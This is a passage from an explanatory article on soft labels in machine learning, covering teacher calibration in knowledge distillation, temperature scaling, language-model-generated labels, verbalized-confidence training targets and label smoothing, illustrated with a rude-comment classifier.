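The teacher's labels are better as long as the number of similar comments is below

p(1 − p) / (t − p)²

which is 84 for the teacher that predicts 0.75 and about five for the one that predicts 0.9. A good teacher needs an advantage over the student, such as more training data or extra information about each case. It also shouldn't have memorised the cases that it labels. A teacher that outputs 0.999 for every training comment labelled 1 passes on the hard labels almost unchanged.

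#### What the temperature does

Developers often divide the teacher's logits by a temperature above 1 before training the student. This makes differences between confident predictions easier to learn. Teacher predictions of 0.99 and 0.999 differ by only 0.009, but at a temperature of 4 they become 0.76 and 0.85.

The student's calibration depends on whether the developer divides only the teacher's logits by the temperature or the student's as well. If the developer divides both during training, the loss is lowest when the student's logits before division equal the teacher's. After training, without the division, the student predicts 0.99 and 0.999, as the teacher did. If the developer divides only the teacher's logits, the student learns to predict 0.76 and 0.85, which improves its calibration if the teacher was overconfident by that much but makes it underconfident if the teacher was calibrated.

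In *The Role of Teacher Calibration in Knowledge Distillation*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2025) trained two kinds of student on CIFAR-100 with 17 different teachers. The teacher's calibration error explained about 90% of the variation in the students' accuracy, while the teacher's accuracy explained 68% for one kind of student and 56% for the other. Softening the teachers' outputs raised student accuracy by 0.1 to 1.0 percentage points in six pairs of similar networks.

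Kim and colleagues describe an overconfident teacher's output as a mixture of calibrated probabilities and the hard label. Suppose the student's loss weights the teacher's output by 0.9 and the hard label by 0.1. If half of the teacher's output is in effect the hard label, the hard label's total weight is 0.1 + (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.55. The student then gets much less information about how uncertain each case is.

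These results are about the student's accuracy, not its calibration. They also don't show whether the teacher's calibration itself helps, because a less overconfident teacher gives softer labels, which may help the student simply by reducing overfitting.

### Language models as teachers

A developer can prompt a language model to judge whether a comment is rude and use its answer as a soft label. The label might be the probability the model assigns to the token "yes", a percentage it writes in its reply, or the share of yes answers over repeated attempts. In each case, the student learns the language model's average answer. If the model's output is yes in all ten attempts, the label is 1, even if only 70% of readers would agree.

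The quality of such labels can vary widely. In Singer and colleagues' experiment, the combined votes of eleven language models were well calibrated, but Huang and colleagues' results suggest that token probabilities from a single instruction-tuned model are likely to be overconfident.

How the developer converts a model's output into a label also affects calibration and accuracy. When Luo and colleagues labelled their generated pictures with CLIP's own probabilities for all 100 classes, the trained network's ECE was 0.528, and its accuracy fell from 78.8% to 66.6%. The labels that gave an ECE of 0.013 came from the same model, but used only the two blended classes and a tuned scale.

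Known answers can improve these labels. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how researchers trained a language model to state its confidence in its own answers. The label for each answer was

λ × success rate on the question + (1 − λ) × correctness of the answer

where correctness is 1 or 0. With λ = 0, the labels were hard, and the squared error was the highest of the five settings. With λ = 1, right and wrong answers to the same question had the same label, so the model couldn't learn to tell them apart.

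High values of λ can also give a wrong answer a higher label than a correct one. Suppose the model succeeds on 20% of attempts at a hard question and 80% of attempts at an easy one. With λ = 0.75, a correct answer to the hard question gets 0.4 and a wrong answer to the easy one gets 0.6. With λ = 0.5, the correct answer gets 0.6 and the wrong one gets 0.4. The probability that a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one was about 80% at λ = 0.5 and 76% at λ = 0.75.

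In theory, hard labels work best with unlimited data, because their average is exactly the probability that an answer is correct. Any λ above 0 pulls that average towards the question's success rate. The poor result at λ = 0 suggests that noise in the hard labels did more harm than this bias would have.

### Does the softness match the case?

Suppose half the comments in a set seem rude to every reader, and each of the others seems rude to 70% of readers. With enough voters, nearly every majority-vote label is 1. Label smoothing at e = 0.3 changes each 1 to 0.85, which is also the average vote fraction. A model that learns to output 0.85 for every comment has a soft-label ECE of zero, but each prediction is 0.15 away from the comment's vote fraction. A model trained on vote fractions can learn to predict 1 for the undisputed comments and 0.7 for the disputed ones.

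Mixup's labels vary because the blending ratio is random. An undisputed comment can get a label of 0.6 after blending, while a disputed one that is barely blended keeps a label close to 0 or 1. Luo and colleagues relabelled the blended pictures, which makes the softness of each label depend on the picture rather than on the ratio.

A teacher can give disputed comments softer labels if it has learned to recognise them. For example, a developer with votes on 2,000 comments could train a teacher on the vote fractions and use it to label a million more. The developer could then collect votes on a few hundred other comments to check whether those the teacher labels 0.7 get 70% yes votes, and whether the most disputed ones get the labels closest to 0.5. Label smoothing can't give the most disputed comments the softest labels, because it makes every label equally soft.
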